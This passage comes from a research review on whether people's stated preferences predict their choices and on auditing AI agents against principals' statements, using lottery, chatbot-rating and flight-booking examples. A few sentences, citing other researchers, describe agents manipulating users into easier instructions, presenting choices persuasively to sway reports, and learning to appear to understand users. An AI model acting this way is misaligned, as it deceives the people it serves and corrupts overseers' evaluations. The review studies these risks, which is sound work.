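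Predictions from past choices were more accurate for 46% of people, predictions from instructions were more accurate for 28%, and there was no difference for the rest. Past choices had a larger advantage for people whose tastes fit standard economic theory less well. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the standard theory the preference shouldn't reverse. To describe this taste, the person would have to say that they especially like certainty, and how much. Each such reversal lowered accuracy by about 4 points for predictions from instructions and about 2.6 points for predictions from choices. For people who showed no reversals, the two kinds of prediction were about equally accurate.

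People also chose which of the two agents should act for them. When one agent did better than the other, only 56% of people had picked it, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most had picked the agent they expected to do better, so their expectations were often wrong. But the agents were tested on only 13 new choices, and with so few, an agent that is slightly better in general will often score slightly worse by luck, which people could not have predicted however well they knew themselves.

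### The limit that inconsistency sets

A person's inconsistency limits how often any agent can match their choices. Suppose someone chooses the lottery they prefer with probability q, and otherwise chooses the other one because they waver or misread. An agent that knew which lottery they preferred would match their choices with probability q, and no agent could do better. The formula for raters who compare the same answers twice also applies here, so someone who repeats 75% of their choices has a q of about 85%. An agent that matched 85% of their choices would therefore be making no mistakes about what they prefer.

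Ellis and Huang didn't show people exactly the same pair twice, so nobody knows the highest accuracy possible in their experiment. If it was 85%, an agent could do at most 20 percentage points better than the one that knew nothing. The agent that saw people's instructions did six points better, and the one that saw their choices did nine points better. If the limit was 78%, the agent that saw choices gained nine of a possible 13 points. There are some signs that the limit was well below 100%. The agent that saw people's choices predicted 99% of their new choices between easy pairs, but only about 70% of the others, which included many where it is less obvious which lottery is better. A standard economic model fitted to each person's choices got 75% right overall, about the same as Claude, which suggests that there was little more to learn from 13 choices.

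One way to allow for inconsistency is to question people twice. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews and compared the agents' survey answers with those of the people interviewed. The agents matched people's answers 83% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, their agent would match about 66%. This benchmark is slightly lenient. Someone who picks the option they prefer in 90% of two-option choices (a q of 90%) repeats 82% of their choices, but an agent that knows their preferences matches 90%, about 110% of the benchmark.

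### Knowing a preference and putting it into words

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggled to articulate what they liked. The best evidence for this in the experiment is the instructions Claude wrote. Claude had the same information and the same task as the person, but its instructions led to predictions almost as good as those from the choices themselves. Words can therefore describe these preferences well enough for an agent to act on them.

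People wrote an average of 239 characters, compared with Claude's 1,546. They used words such as "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. An instruction like "go for the better chance unless the prize is tiny" (an invented example) may be accurate, but an agent has to guess what counts as tiny.

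These results don't show whether people knew what they had left out. Claude inferred a pattern from 13 choices, as an outside observer would. Someone who wrote a vague instruction may have known their preference without finding the words for it, may not have realised that the agent needed more detail, or may never have noticed the pattern. Choices helped most for people with complicated tastes, but that doesn't settle the question, because a complicated pattern is harder both to describe and to notice.

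Researchers could learn more by showing each person Claude's description of them mixed in with descriptions of other people, much as Harries and colleagues did with doctors and bar charts. Someone who picks out their own description and says "yes, that's what I meant" probably lacked only the words, while someone who rejects an accurate description seems to be wrong about what they like.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI. When GPT-5.4 followed instructions it had written itself, only 71% of its predictions were correct, no better than with people's own instructions. When it followed Claude's instructions, 74% were correct. GPT-5.4 had seen all 13 choices and still described them less usefully than Claude had. This is another reason not to equate poor instructions with poor self-knowledge, since a writer can have the necessary information and still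 write a poor instruction.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. They gave everyone the same goal, to get as much as possible of the $4,000 between the least the seller should accept and the most the buyer should pay. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could try out their own as often as they liked. Even so, some people's agents got much better deals than others'. Differences in the text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in outcomes, and people's measured characteristics for about 17%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". Some of what they measured must be skill at haggling, since a person who knows the goal may still choose a bad strategy, but none of it can be ignorance of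 the goal, because participants were told what it was.

### Seven sliders and 29,347 answers

Chatbot users may tick a box saying that they want concise or creative answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, to examine how well such general statements match what people reward.

Participants in PRISM first used sliders to show how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of these qualities: whether an answer is helpful, factual, well written, safe and creative, whether it covers several viewpoints, and whether it reflects the person's values. Participants then had up to seven conversations, in which they sent each opening message to as many as four chatbots at once and rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

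Nearly everyone wants helpful and factual answers, and the average slider settings for both were close to 90 out of 100. The researchers therefore looked at relative priorities, meaning how far each person had set a slider above or below their own average. They then asked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more:

weight on a quality = β + γ × the person's priority.

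Here β is the weight for someone with an average priority. If γ is above zero, priorities match ratings. The difficulty is deciding how factual or safe each answer is, which Chen and colleagues did in three ways.

| How they measured a quality | Example | Average γ over the seven qualities |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Phrases urging caution, for safety | 0.08 |
| A mix of 12 text features, chosen to predict how people perceive the quality | Length, lists, refusals and others, for safety | 0.42 |
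| How other participants perceived answers from the same chatbot | Their average safety rating | 0.93 |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so by that measure people's priorities had no detectable link to their ratings. By the third measure, priorities and ratings did match. People who put safety first tended to give higher ratings to chatbots that other people found safe.

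Even this effect is small on a 100-point scale. Longer answers scored 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation in length, though no slider covered length. The researchers had planned the comparison in the first row as their main test and added the full comparison of all three measures later. But the difference between the first and third measures appeared in all 50 random splits of the participants that they used to check it.

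### Four explanations for a weak match

People may not know what they reward, but the match in the third row is evidence that this is not the whole explanation. If it were, their priorities should not have matched their ratings, no matter how the researchers measured the qualities. The match is weak, however, so people may still be unaware of much of what they reward.

Another explanation is that the text features measured the wrong things. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words. Readers did not find answers with more of these noticeably more factual, but they did find longer answers more factual. Phrases urging caution were almost unrelated to how safe an answer seemed. A person who wants factual answers and favours those that seem factual could therefore look inconsistent only because the researchers' measure did not capture what seemed factual to that person.

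Averaging could also explain the better match in the third row. An average of many people's impressions contains less random error than one person's, and people who find a chatbot good in one respect tend to find it good in others. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with a different quality, such as a person's priority for safety with a chatbot's reputation for creativity. The average γ then fell from 0.93 to about −0.06. Priorities also matched the ratings after the researchers removed each chatbot's general reputation. The match therefore depends partly on the particular quality, but averaging may have made it look stronger compared with the text measures. One of those measures, the mix of 12 features, did not predict well how people perceived the answers.

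Finally, people may want different things at different times. Length mattered more when the opening message was long or the topic was controversial. People can't express this with a single slider, even if they know exactly how their wishes vary.

PRISM participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that 49% of the 1,500 respondents asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some even wanted unpopular views. Two people could therefore set the "factual" slider to 90 and reward opposite answers without either being inconsistent. Many respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked.

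The four explanations could all be true at once, and Chen and colleagues can't say how much each contributes. Their evidence is strongest for mismatched measures. If someone's stated priorities don't match their ratings, a critic should therefore check what the person meant before concluding that they don't know what they want.

### Asking for shorter answers

After each conversation, people could also write comments, and some said that the answers were too long or too short. Chen and colleagues used these comments to test a more specific kind of statement. For each person, they took the share of their other conversations in which they had asked for shorter answers and subtracted the share in which they had asked for longer ones. Roughly,

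extra points for a longer answer = 5.6 − 6.2 × net share of requests for shorter answers.

Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would give a longer answer about 2.5 extra points instead of 5.6, while someone who asked for longer answers equally often would give it about 8.7. The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given. Relative slider settings added no detectable information about how much a person rewarded length.

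Making such a request had no clear connection with how the person had rated length in the same conversation. This is surprising, since one would expect the closest match there. Perhaps people sometimes rated a long answer highest because it was the best available, then complained that it was too long. The software that detected these requests also missed about four in five of them, mostly because people hadn't asked directly. Better detection might show a stronger or weaker link.

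People also reported how much each quality had mattered when they chose their favourite answer. These reports were closely related to how well they thought the answer did on that quality, but only weakly related to the features of the text. A person who says they chose an answer because it was helpful may be correctly describing their impression without knowing that bullet points helped create it. But people gave their reasons and impressions in the same questionnaire, after the conversation, so they may have rated an answer as helpful partly because they had just decided that helpfulness was why they chose it.

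### Why past ratings didn't help much either

In PRISM, choices did not have the advantage they had in the lottery experiment. A model based only on what people like in general correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's slider settings did not improve accuracy, and adding their comments from other conversations improved it by 0.13 percentage points. Using each person's past ratings to estimate how much they rewarded length and other features made no detectable difference. Improving the general model without any personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

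People seemed to have stable tastes, especially about length, but six or so conversations were too few to reveal them. When the researchers estimated each person's tastes from each half of their conversations separately, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. An economist can design a lottery to isolate one trade-off, whereas two chatbot answers may differ in length, tone, accuracy and many other ways. Two choices can therefore be as informative as a paragraph of instructions in one setting and almost uninformative in another.

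### Ranking reasons for wanting help

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, are much more pessimistic about what people can report. They had GPT-5 write descriptions of 16 work emails that varied in four ways, including how urgent they were and how much effort a reply would take. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs and chose which email they would rather have AI help answering. Effort strongly influenced their choices, while urgency had no effect on average. Yet when people ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

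An assistant that offered help according to the stated ranking would have predicted 57.7% of the choices. Giving all four factors equal weight would have predicted 58.9%, and using weights based on the choices would have predicted 61.3%. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and easy to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work.

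These explanations are plausible, but the evidence that people got their own preferences backwards is weaker than it looks. Urgency and effort had almost the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18), but the researchers turned these ranks into weights of 40% and 30%. The difference in accuracy was 27 choices out of 750, and the weights based on choices seem to have come from the same 750 choices they were predicting, which would raise their accuracy.

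A factor can also matter to everyone and have no effect on average. Suppose half the participants want an AI to help with urgent emails because they are short of time, and the other half want to write urgent emails themselves because a mistake would have serious consequences. Everyone could truthfully rank urgency first, but their opposite choices would cancel out in the average. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare each person's ranking with enough of that person's own choices, as Morris and colleagues did with homes. Lai and colleagues made this comparison for each participant, but 15 choices among emails that vary in four ways provide weak evidence.

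### What an hour's interview leaves out

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 people for about an hour, asking follow-up questions based on what they said. The participants then said what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas, such as how to divide something or which of two obligations to put first. The researchers had a language model predict these answers from the interview.

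With the interview, the model got 40.0% right, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Always giving the most common answer got 40.7% right. The interview did help the model guess people's personality type.

Su and colleagues used another AI model to examine the wrong predictions. For 85% of those on multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. In a separate check of all 782 combinations of person and dilemma, it found only nine in which the person had explicitly said what they do in that kind of situation. Where it found relevant evidence, the answer favoured by that evidence was right 35% of the time, less often than the most common answer was. For example, people had described themselves as loyal or cautious, and many dilemmas offered both a loyal option and a cautious one.

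This is weak evidence about whether people knew how they would answer, because the interviewer had hardly asked. It also doesn't conflict with the success of Park and colleagues' agents. Those agents mostly answered survey questions about general attitudes, which people are likely to talk about in an interview. Even agents given only people's demographics reached 74% of the consistency benchmark, compared with 83% for agents given interviews. With 46 participants, Su and colleagues could have missed a benefit of up to about three percentage points. They also didn't ask anyone the same dilemma twice, so participants might have changed some of the unpredictable answers if asked again.

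Even when people can correct a description of themselves and recognise themselves in it, they may choose differently from an agent that follows it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people build agents to represent them on household energy use. Most came to think their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when the people and their agents later answered the same questions separately, their answers matched only some of the time.

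### Which statements carried information

The table compares how much different kinds of statement improved predictions of what people chose.

| What people provided | What the researchers compared it with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about lotteries (Ellis and Huang) | An agent that knew nothing about the person | +6 points |
| Slider settings (Chen and colleagues) | A model of what people like in general | −0.2 to 0 points |
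| Comments on other conversations (Chen and colleagues) | A model of what people like in general | +0.1 points |
| A ranking of four factors (Lai and colleagues) | Equal weight for each factor | −1.2 points |
| An hour's interview (Su and colleagues) | A model that knew nothing about the person | +0.8 points, possibly by chance |

The tasks and comparisons are too different for a strict ranking, but in every case the statement had to improve on a prediction that already did well because people are alike. Even a sincere and accurate statement can add nothing to such a prediction. For example, "I want helpful, accurate answers" is almost certainly true of the person who says it, but it doesn't help distinguish that person from everyone else.

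The informative statements were specific and concerned a feature on which people differ. Instructions about lotteries helped predict how much risk a person would take, and requests for shorter answers helped predict how much a person rewarded length. People's general priorities helped somewhat in predicting which chatbots they would like, but not which wording or layout they would prefer. The interviews were informative about personality but told researchers very little about particular decisions.

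For the Lisbon traveller, "I can't face early mornings" would help an agent more than "I care about comfort". Asking the traveller to choose between paying €35 more and getting up at three might help even more. But if the traveller has never weighed the two before, the question may create the preference it seems to reveal.

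## Using a sincere statement as the standard for checking an AI

An auditor who checks an AI agent against what its principal says treats the principal's statement as ground truth. If the statement is wrong, the auditor may fail an agent that understood its principal and pass one that didn't. How often this happens depends on how accurate such statements are and on whether the agent makes the same mistakes as the principal.

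### Why a perfect agent can score 80%

Suppose an auditor shows a traveller 100 pairs of flights and asks which flight in each pair they would want an agent to book. The traveller has a settled intention about every pair but, through haste or a mistaken idea of their own tastes, reports it correctly only 80 times. The auditor then has two agents choose from the same pairs and scores them by how often they match the traveller's answers. The first agent always chooses the flight the traveller really intends, so it scores 80%, and the auditor blames it for the traveller's 20 mistakes. The second agent copies the traveller's answers, so it scores 100% even though it books the wrong flight 20 times.

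More generally, let p be the chance that the statement matches the intention, and q the chance that the agent's choice does. With only two options, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the statement and the agent agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the rate of agreement is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

An auditor who knows p can work backwards to find q:

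q = (a + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.8 and the agent agrees with 77% of the statements, then q is 0.57 / 0.6, or 0.95. Out of 100 statements, the agent matched 76 of the 80 correct ones and happened to share one of the 20 mistakes.

This is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version:

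true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Setting both to p gives the formula for q. Researchers now use the general version to correct the scores that one AI model gives another.

If mistakes are independent and p is above one half, even a perfect agent can't agree with the statements more often than the statements are right. If an agent scores 90% against a traveller who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives a q of 1.17, which is impossible. Either the agent shares some of the traveller's mistakes, the auditor has underestimated the traveller's accuracy, or the agent was lucky.

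Intent alignment depends on what an agent is trying to do, but the calculation measures whether it succeeds. Christiano's assistant, which buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, would have a low q and still be intent-aligned.

### When the correction fails

An auditor usually doesn't know p, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows what an agreement rate of 77% would mean.

| How often the statement is right | How often the agent is right |
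|---|---|
| 100% | 77% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 77% | 100% |

The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 100 pairs of flights, an observed rate of 77% could easily be off by eight percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.6 increases this error to about 14 points, so q could be anything from 81% to 100%. If the traveller were right only 55% of the time, the divisor would be 0.1, which would multiply the original error by ten.

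Even a carefully measured value of p may not carry over to another agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined AI judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. The judges marked one model's answers much less accurately than the other's, and applying a correction measured on one model to both could produce the wrong ranking with high statistical confidence. Similarly, principals who report what they wanted after seeing what an agent did may report less accurately when the agent has presented its choice persuasively.

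Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose an agent learned about travellers from statements like those the auditor is using. It matches the intention in 85% of the cases where the statement is right, but in only 55% of those where the statement is wrong. With p at 0.8, it agrees with 77% of the statements, as the good agent did, so the formula again gives a q of 95%, although the agent is right only 79% of the time.

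Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they check a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the new test detects 80% of cases but appears to detect 96%, because the two tests tend to detect and miss the same patients. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of two corrections for an imperfect standard. The better one worked well when the tests' errors were independent, but both failed when the errors were clearly related. For a real test for precancerous cells, checked against biopsies that miss about a quarter of cases, the two corrections gave estimates of 50% and 89% for the share of cases detected.

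In the extreme case, the auditor checks the agent against the same sentence the agent was given as its instruction. If the traveller says "the cheapest flight" and the agent books it, the match shows that the agent followed the instruction, but not whether the traveller wanted that flight. For evidence of what the traveller wanted, the auditor needs a separate statement that the agent hasn't seen.

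The formula also assumes that the traveller had an intention for every pair. Suppose the traveller has one for only 70 of the 100 pairs, reports all 70 correctly, and answers at random on the other 30. A perfect agent would agree with about 85 of the traveller's answers. If the auditor asked every question twice, the traveller would repeat about 85% of the answers, which would suggest a p of 0.92. The formula would then give a q of 0.92 as well. The agent would appear to misread the traveller 8% of the time, even though it matched every intention the traveller had.

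### Six things an agent could match

Even with perfect measurements, an auditor has to decide what the agent should match. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The last column of the table applies each one to the Lisbon booking.

| Target | What the agent does | What it might book |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | The lowest fare, even with a 20-hour layover |
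| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | A low fare on a reasonable route |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour implies | The noon flight, if they have usually paid to avoid early starts |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | The flight they would pick knowing about the 3 a.m. alarm |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Whichever flight is better for their health and finances |
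| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | Perhaps no flight, if emissions matter enough |

The mathematics of training doesn't determine which of the six targets is right. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward function (the formula that scores an AI's behaviour) could accommodate any of them with minor changes. People who disagree about whether a principal's statement is a good standard are often disagreeing about which target is right.

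### The statement as an order

On one view, a principal's instruction can't misdescribe the task, because the instruction sets the task. This fits Moran's account, on which people settle what they intend by deciding. If the traveller says "book the noon flight", the agent has to book the noon flight, even if the traveller might have enjoyed a different one more.

Payment companies are building systems on this basis. Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an AI agent to do. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, the record combines the buyer's verified identity, their specific instructions and the resulting transaction. If the buyer and the shop later disagree, both can consult it.

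Tests of agents often treat the user's intent as fixed too. *ARE* (2025), a system for testing agents in simulated environments, compares the changes an agent makes with a ground truth, which is the shortest list of changes that completes the task, such as the messages the agent must send. It also checks their order and sometimes their timing. The test designers decide both what the user asks for and what counts as doing it, which in effect sets p to 1.

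Treating a person's sincere statement as the standard stops an agent from overriding them on the grounds that it knows what they really want, and gives both sides something definite to check. But this works only if the instruction is specific enough to settle the case. A tamper-proof record of "a cheap flight" proves that the traveller said it, but not whether €95 is cheap. The statement's authority also doesn't extend to explanations. If the traveller says "Book the noon flight, I always go by price", the first half is an order and the second half is a claim about their criteria, which may be false.

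If people judge an agent only by whether it follows their orders, it also has a reason to influence those orders. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a system rewarded for carrying out instructions might persuade its user to give easier ones. The record of the traveller's request would be genuine and the agent would have followed it, but the traveller might never have asked for that flight without the agent's influence.

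### The statement as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated aim as evidence of what someone wants rather than a definition of it. The method infers which real aims would have led the person to state that aim, given the situations they had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has thought only about places with dirt and grass, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. If the robot then meets lava and follows the reward function literally, it might drive straight through it. But in the places Alice had in mind, penalising lava would have made no difference to the robot's behaviour, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

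The method assumes that people are more likely to state an aim if following it would have served their real aim well in the situations they were thinking of. Write s for the stated aim and w for a possible real one, each as a list of weights on features such as speed or grass. Then

P(w | s) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φₛ) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand, and φₛ is the average mix of features that results from following s in the imagined situations. The product w·φₛ measures how good those results are by the standard of w. A higher β means the person is better at stating their aims. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for everything the person could have said, including s, so the result depends on how well s would have served w compared with the alternatives.

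In an example with invented numbers, an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller cares only about price, and a 40% chance that they would also pay €80 to avoid leaving at 6 a.m. The traveller could have said either "the cheapest flight" or "the cheapest flight after eight".

If the traveller was thinking of a route with only daytime flights, both instructions would have produced the same booking. Either kind of traveller is then equally likely to ask for "the cheapest flight", so the chance that they hate early starts stays at 40%. But if they were choosing between a €60 flight at 6 a.m. and a €95 flight at noon, someone who hated early starts would have been the equivalent of €45 worse off with the cheapest, even after the saving. With β at 0.05 per euro, the chance that they hate early starts falls to about 7%.

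In the first case, the agent still has to decide. Booking the early flight carries a 40% chance of losing €45, or €18 on average. Booking the noon flight carries a 60% chance of losing €35, or €21 on average. The early flight is slightly better on average, but the noon flight has the smaller worst-case loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan cautiously, choosing the route that did best under the least favourable plausible aim. In simulations, it entered lava much less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. They admit that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar good things, like a giant pot of gold, and expected that asking the designer questions would become an important part of the solution. The agent could also ask the traveller.

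*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method by asking the designer such questions. It still assumed that the designer implicitly knows the true aim, so it does not cover people who form a preference only when asked. The original method also treated people's errors as independent, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors for later work. Many of the errors psychologists have found are systematic. If a traveller keeps mentioning price because it is easy to put into words, an agent that assumes independent errors will treat each mention as new evidence and become more confident in the wrong aim. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers have since applied similar models to ordinary language as well as to reward functions.

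Two systems from November 2026 use further evidence to check an agent's work. *LiveAsset* (2026) learns a user's intents from the corrections they make. In one example, an agent drafts a product review that includes the claim "I save 10 min." The system has learned that personal claims in a review should reflect the user's own experience, so it checks the claim and makes the agent revise the review if the claim fails. It checks each result after the agent has used its tools but before the user sees it, which is early enough to fix a draft but may be too late if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

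In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent looks for evidence against an action before taking it. An agent that books travel, for example, might search the traveller's messages for complaints about early flights before booking one. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this check improved results by 12.7 percentage points over the same agent without it. However, the agent can find only objections that have left some trace, so it would find no complaint from a traveller who would dislike a 6 a.m. flight but has never taken one.

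### Choices instead of statements

An agent could also learn from people's behavior instead of their statements. In the lottery experiment, people's past choices predicted their new choices slightly better than their instructions did. But the researchers scored both by how well they predicted choices, which assumes that people choose what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. If a traveller always books the cheapest flight, however early it leaves, the explanation in each row of the table fits equally well.

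| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses |
|---|---|
| To save money | Sensibly |
| To sleep well | Badly, because they always forget how much they hate early starts |
| To waste as much money as possible | By always picking what serves this aim worst |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit |

This can be proved by imagining, for any want, someone who has it but would behave exactly like this traveller whatever they wanted. That person fits all the evidence, so the evidence can't rule the want out. More observations don't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the traveller would do in every possible situation.

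Scientists usually deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that preferring the simplest one didn't solve the problem. Any explanation has to reproduce the traveller's behaviour, and the explanation that the traveller wants nothing and just acts this way contains little else, so it is close to the shortest possible. The explanation that the traveller wants to waste money and always fails is barely longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses both parts. An explanation that most people would accept has to specify the traveller's particular biases and how strong each one is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this last point informally and didn't prove it.

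They also give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with four tens, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. These opposite wants lead to the same move. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which she wants, but only with assumptions about how people pursue their aims.

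Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They don't conclude that learning from choices is hopeless. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Morris and colleagues relied on one when they assumed that participants usually chose the home they valued more.

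If the traveller says "I hate early starts, I just keep forgetting", that doesn't settle the matter on its own, though most people would accept it. Speaking is also something people do, so the same argument applies to it, and an observer needs the further assumption that people mostly say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values vary with details such as the order of the questions. They cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Statements and choices both need assumptions before they count as evidence, but the assumptions are different, so each kind of evidence can help to correct the other.

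Gabriel has other objections to relying on choices. People sometimes choose things that harm them, or want little because they have never had much. They also rarely face emergencies, so their past behaviour is weak evidence of what they would want in one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough. Choices can also be influenced. If an advert manipulates people into buying something, a system that learns from purchases will register it as something they like.

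### Considered judgment and the norms of a good assistant

If a person's statements and choices can both be mistaken, an agent could aim for what the person would want after thinking carefully with all the relevant facts. Gabriel finds this idea attractive but sees two problems with it. Someone has to decide how to correct the person's actual preferences, and a rational, well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. He instead favours principles that people with different values could fairly agree on.

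In practice, nobody can observe what the ideally informed traveller would choose. The closest an auditor can get is to tell the real traveller about the 3 a.m. alarm, give them a day to think, and ask again. The second answer is still a statement, though a better-informed one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose judging an AI by how a good assistant should behave. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the person wants, and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It respects the values behind a request and won't harm other people on the person's behalf. They still consider it reasonable for an AI to match a person's preferences in narrow tasks where people usually know how to trade one thing against another, such as travel planning. They are mainly concerned with assistants that help someone in many areas of life over a long time, as the person's preferences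 change.

Norms like these are useful to an auditor because some of them don't depend on p. The agent's records show whether it asked before buying a non-refundable ticket, and whether it mentioned that an airline was paying it commission. The auditor can check both without knowing which flight the traveller wanted. But an agent can ask all the right questions and still book the wrong flight, and an auditor who checks only the norms won't detect the mistake.

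Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that AI should meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law, whatever people prefer. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest answers but reward answers that agree with them. They therefore favor people's stated aspirations over their choices, but recommend that developers use something other than approval to test whether AI meets those aspirations. For example, developers can score forecasts against what happened, and business plans by whether the business survived.

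This works well for facts, but less well for the traveller's booking. Kazeev and Phan say that the measure of competence depends on the user's goal, so someone still has to find out what the goal is, and will probably start by asking. Their minimum standard would stop an agent from lying about the fare, or from exaggerating how bad the early flight would be for the traveller's own good, but the agent still wouldn't know how much weight to give the traveller's sleep.

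### Asking better questions

All of these standards still depend partly on what people say, so it helps to question them in ways that avoid known errors. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, found no work explicitly aimed at helping people express their values, goals or preferences better. But the psychological experiments suggest several practical steps.

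It is better to ask people about concrete cases than to ask them to explain their choices in general terms. General explanations often rely on theories about what usually matters, and words like "cheap" or "factual" mean different things to different people. A traveller who chooses between €60 at 6 a.m. and €95 at noon doesn't need a theory, and the agent doesn't have to interpret "cheap". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) recommends something similar for values. It defines them as criteria that people use in choosing for their own sake, so researchers can ask about choices people have made. Past choices are also safer to ask about than invented ones, because people may form a new preference in response to an unfamiliar question instead of reporting one they already had.

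Repeating a question after a few days reveals careless and unsettled answers. As with the raters who compared the same answers twice, the share of answers that someone repeats also gives a rough estimate of p, provided that their mistakes are independent. Auditors should look at the individual answers as well as the average. If the traveller keeps changing their mind about one kind of flight, they may have no settled intention about it, and the auditor shouldn't count either booking as a mistake. Changing the wording and the order of the options helps to reveal answers that depend on how the question was put. But someone who makes the same mistake every time, such as a traveller who always wrongly says that comfort comes first, would still seem perfectly reliable.

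**The agent can't influence an answer that was recorded before the traveller saw the result.** In the choice blindness experiments, people found reasons for whatever option was in front of them. A traveller who sees a confirmed booking may do the same, especially if the agent has explained why it is a good choice.

Many evaluations instead ask users afterwards how well an AI understood them. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire for this in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. People gave clearly higher scores to a travel agent that correctly recommended sights in London, England, than to one that recommended sights in London, Ontario. That mistake is easy to spot. The researchers warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn to appear to understand users without actually understanding them. They recommend combining any training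 signal based on the questionnaire with measures that don't depend on the user's impression.

A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined automatic checks on AI agents that handle transactions, and found that the checker caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault. If such a checker reports no faults, its users can't put any limit on how many there are. People may be no better, since Wu's raters objected to only 9% of swapped answers. An auditor could measure what share of errors a person notices by planting known ones. Suppose a principal reviews 200 draft bookings, 20 of which the auditor has altered to break the principal's recorded instructions. If the principal objects to five of those 20, they notice about a quarter of errors. Three objections among the other 180 would then suggest about 12 real errors, assuming all three were justified.

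Comparing a person's answer with what informed observers say is the best way to find mistakes that the person makes consistently. Someone who has seen a traveller's last hundred bookings may notice that the traveller always pays to avoid early starts, whatever they say about price.

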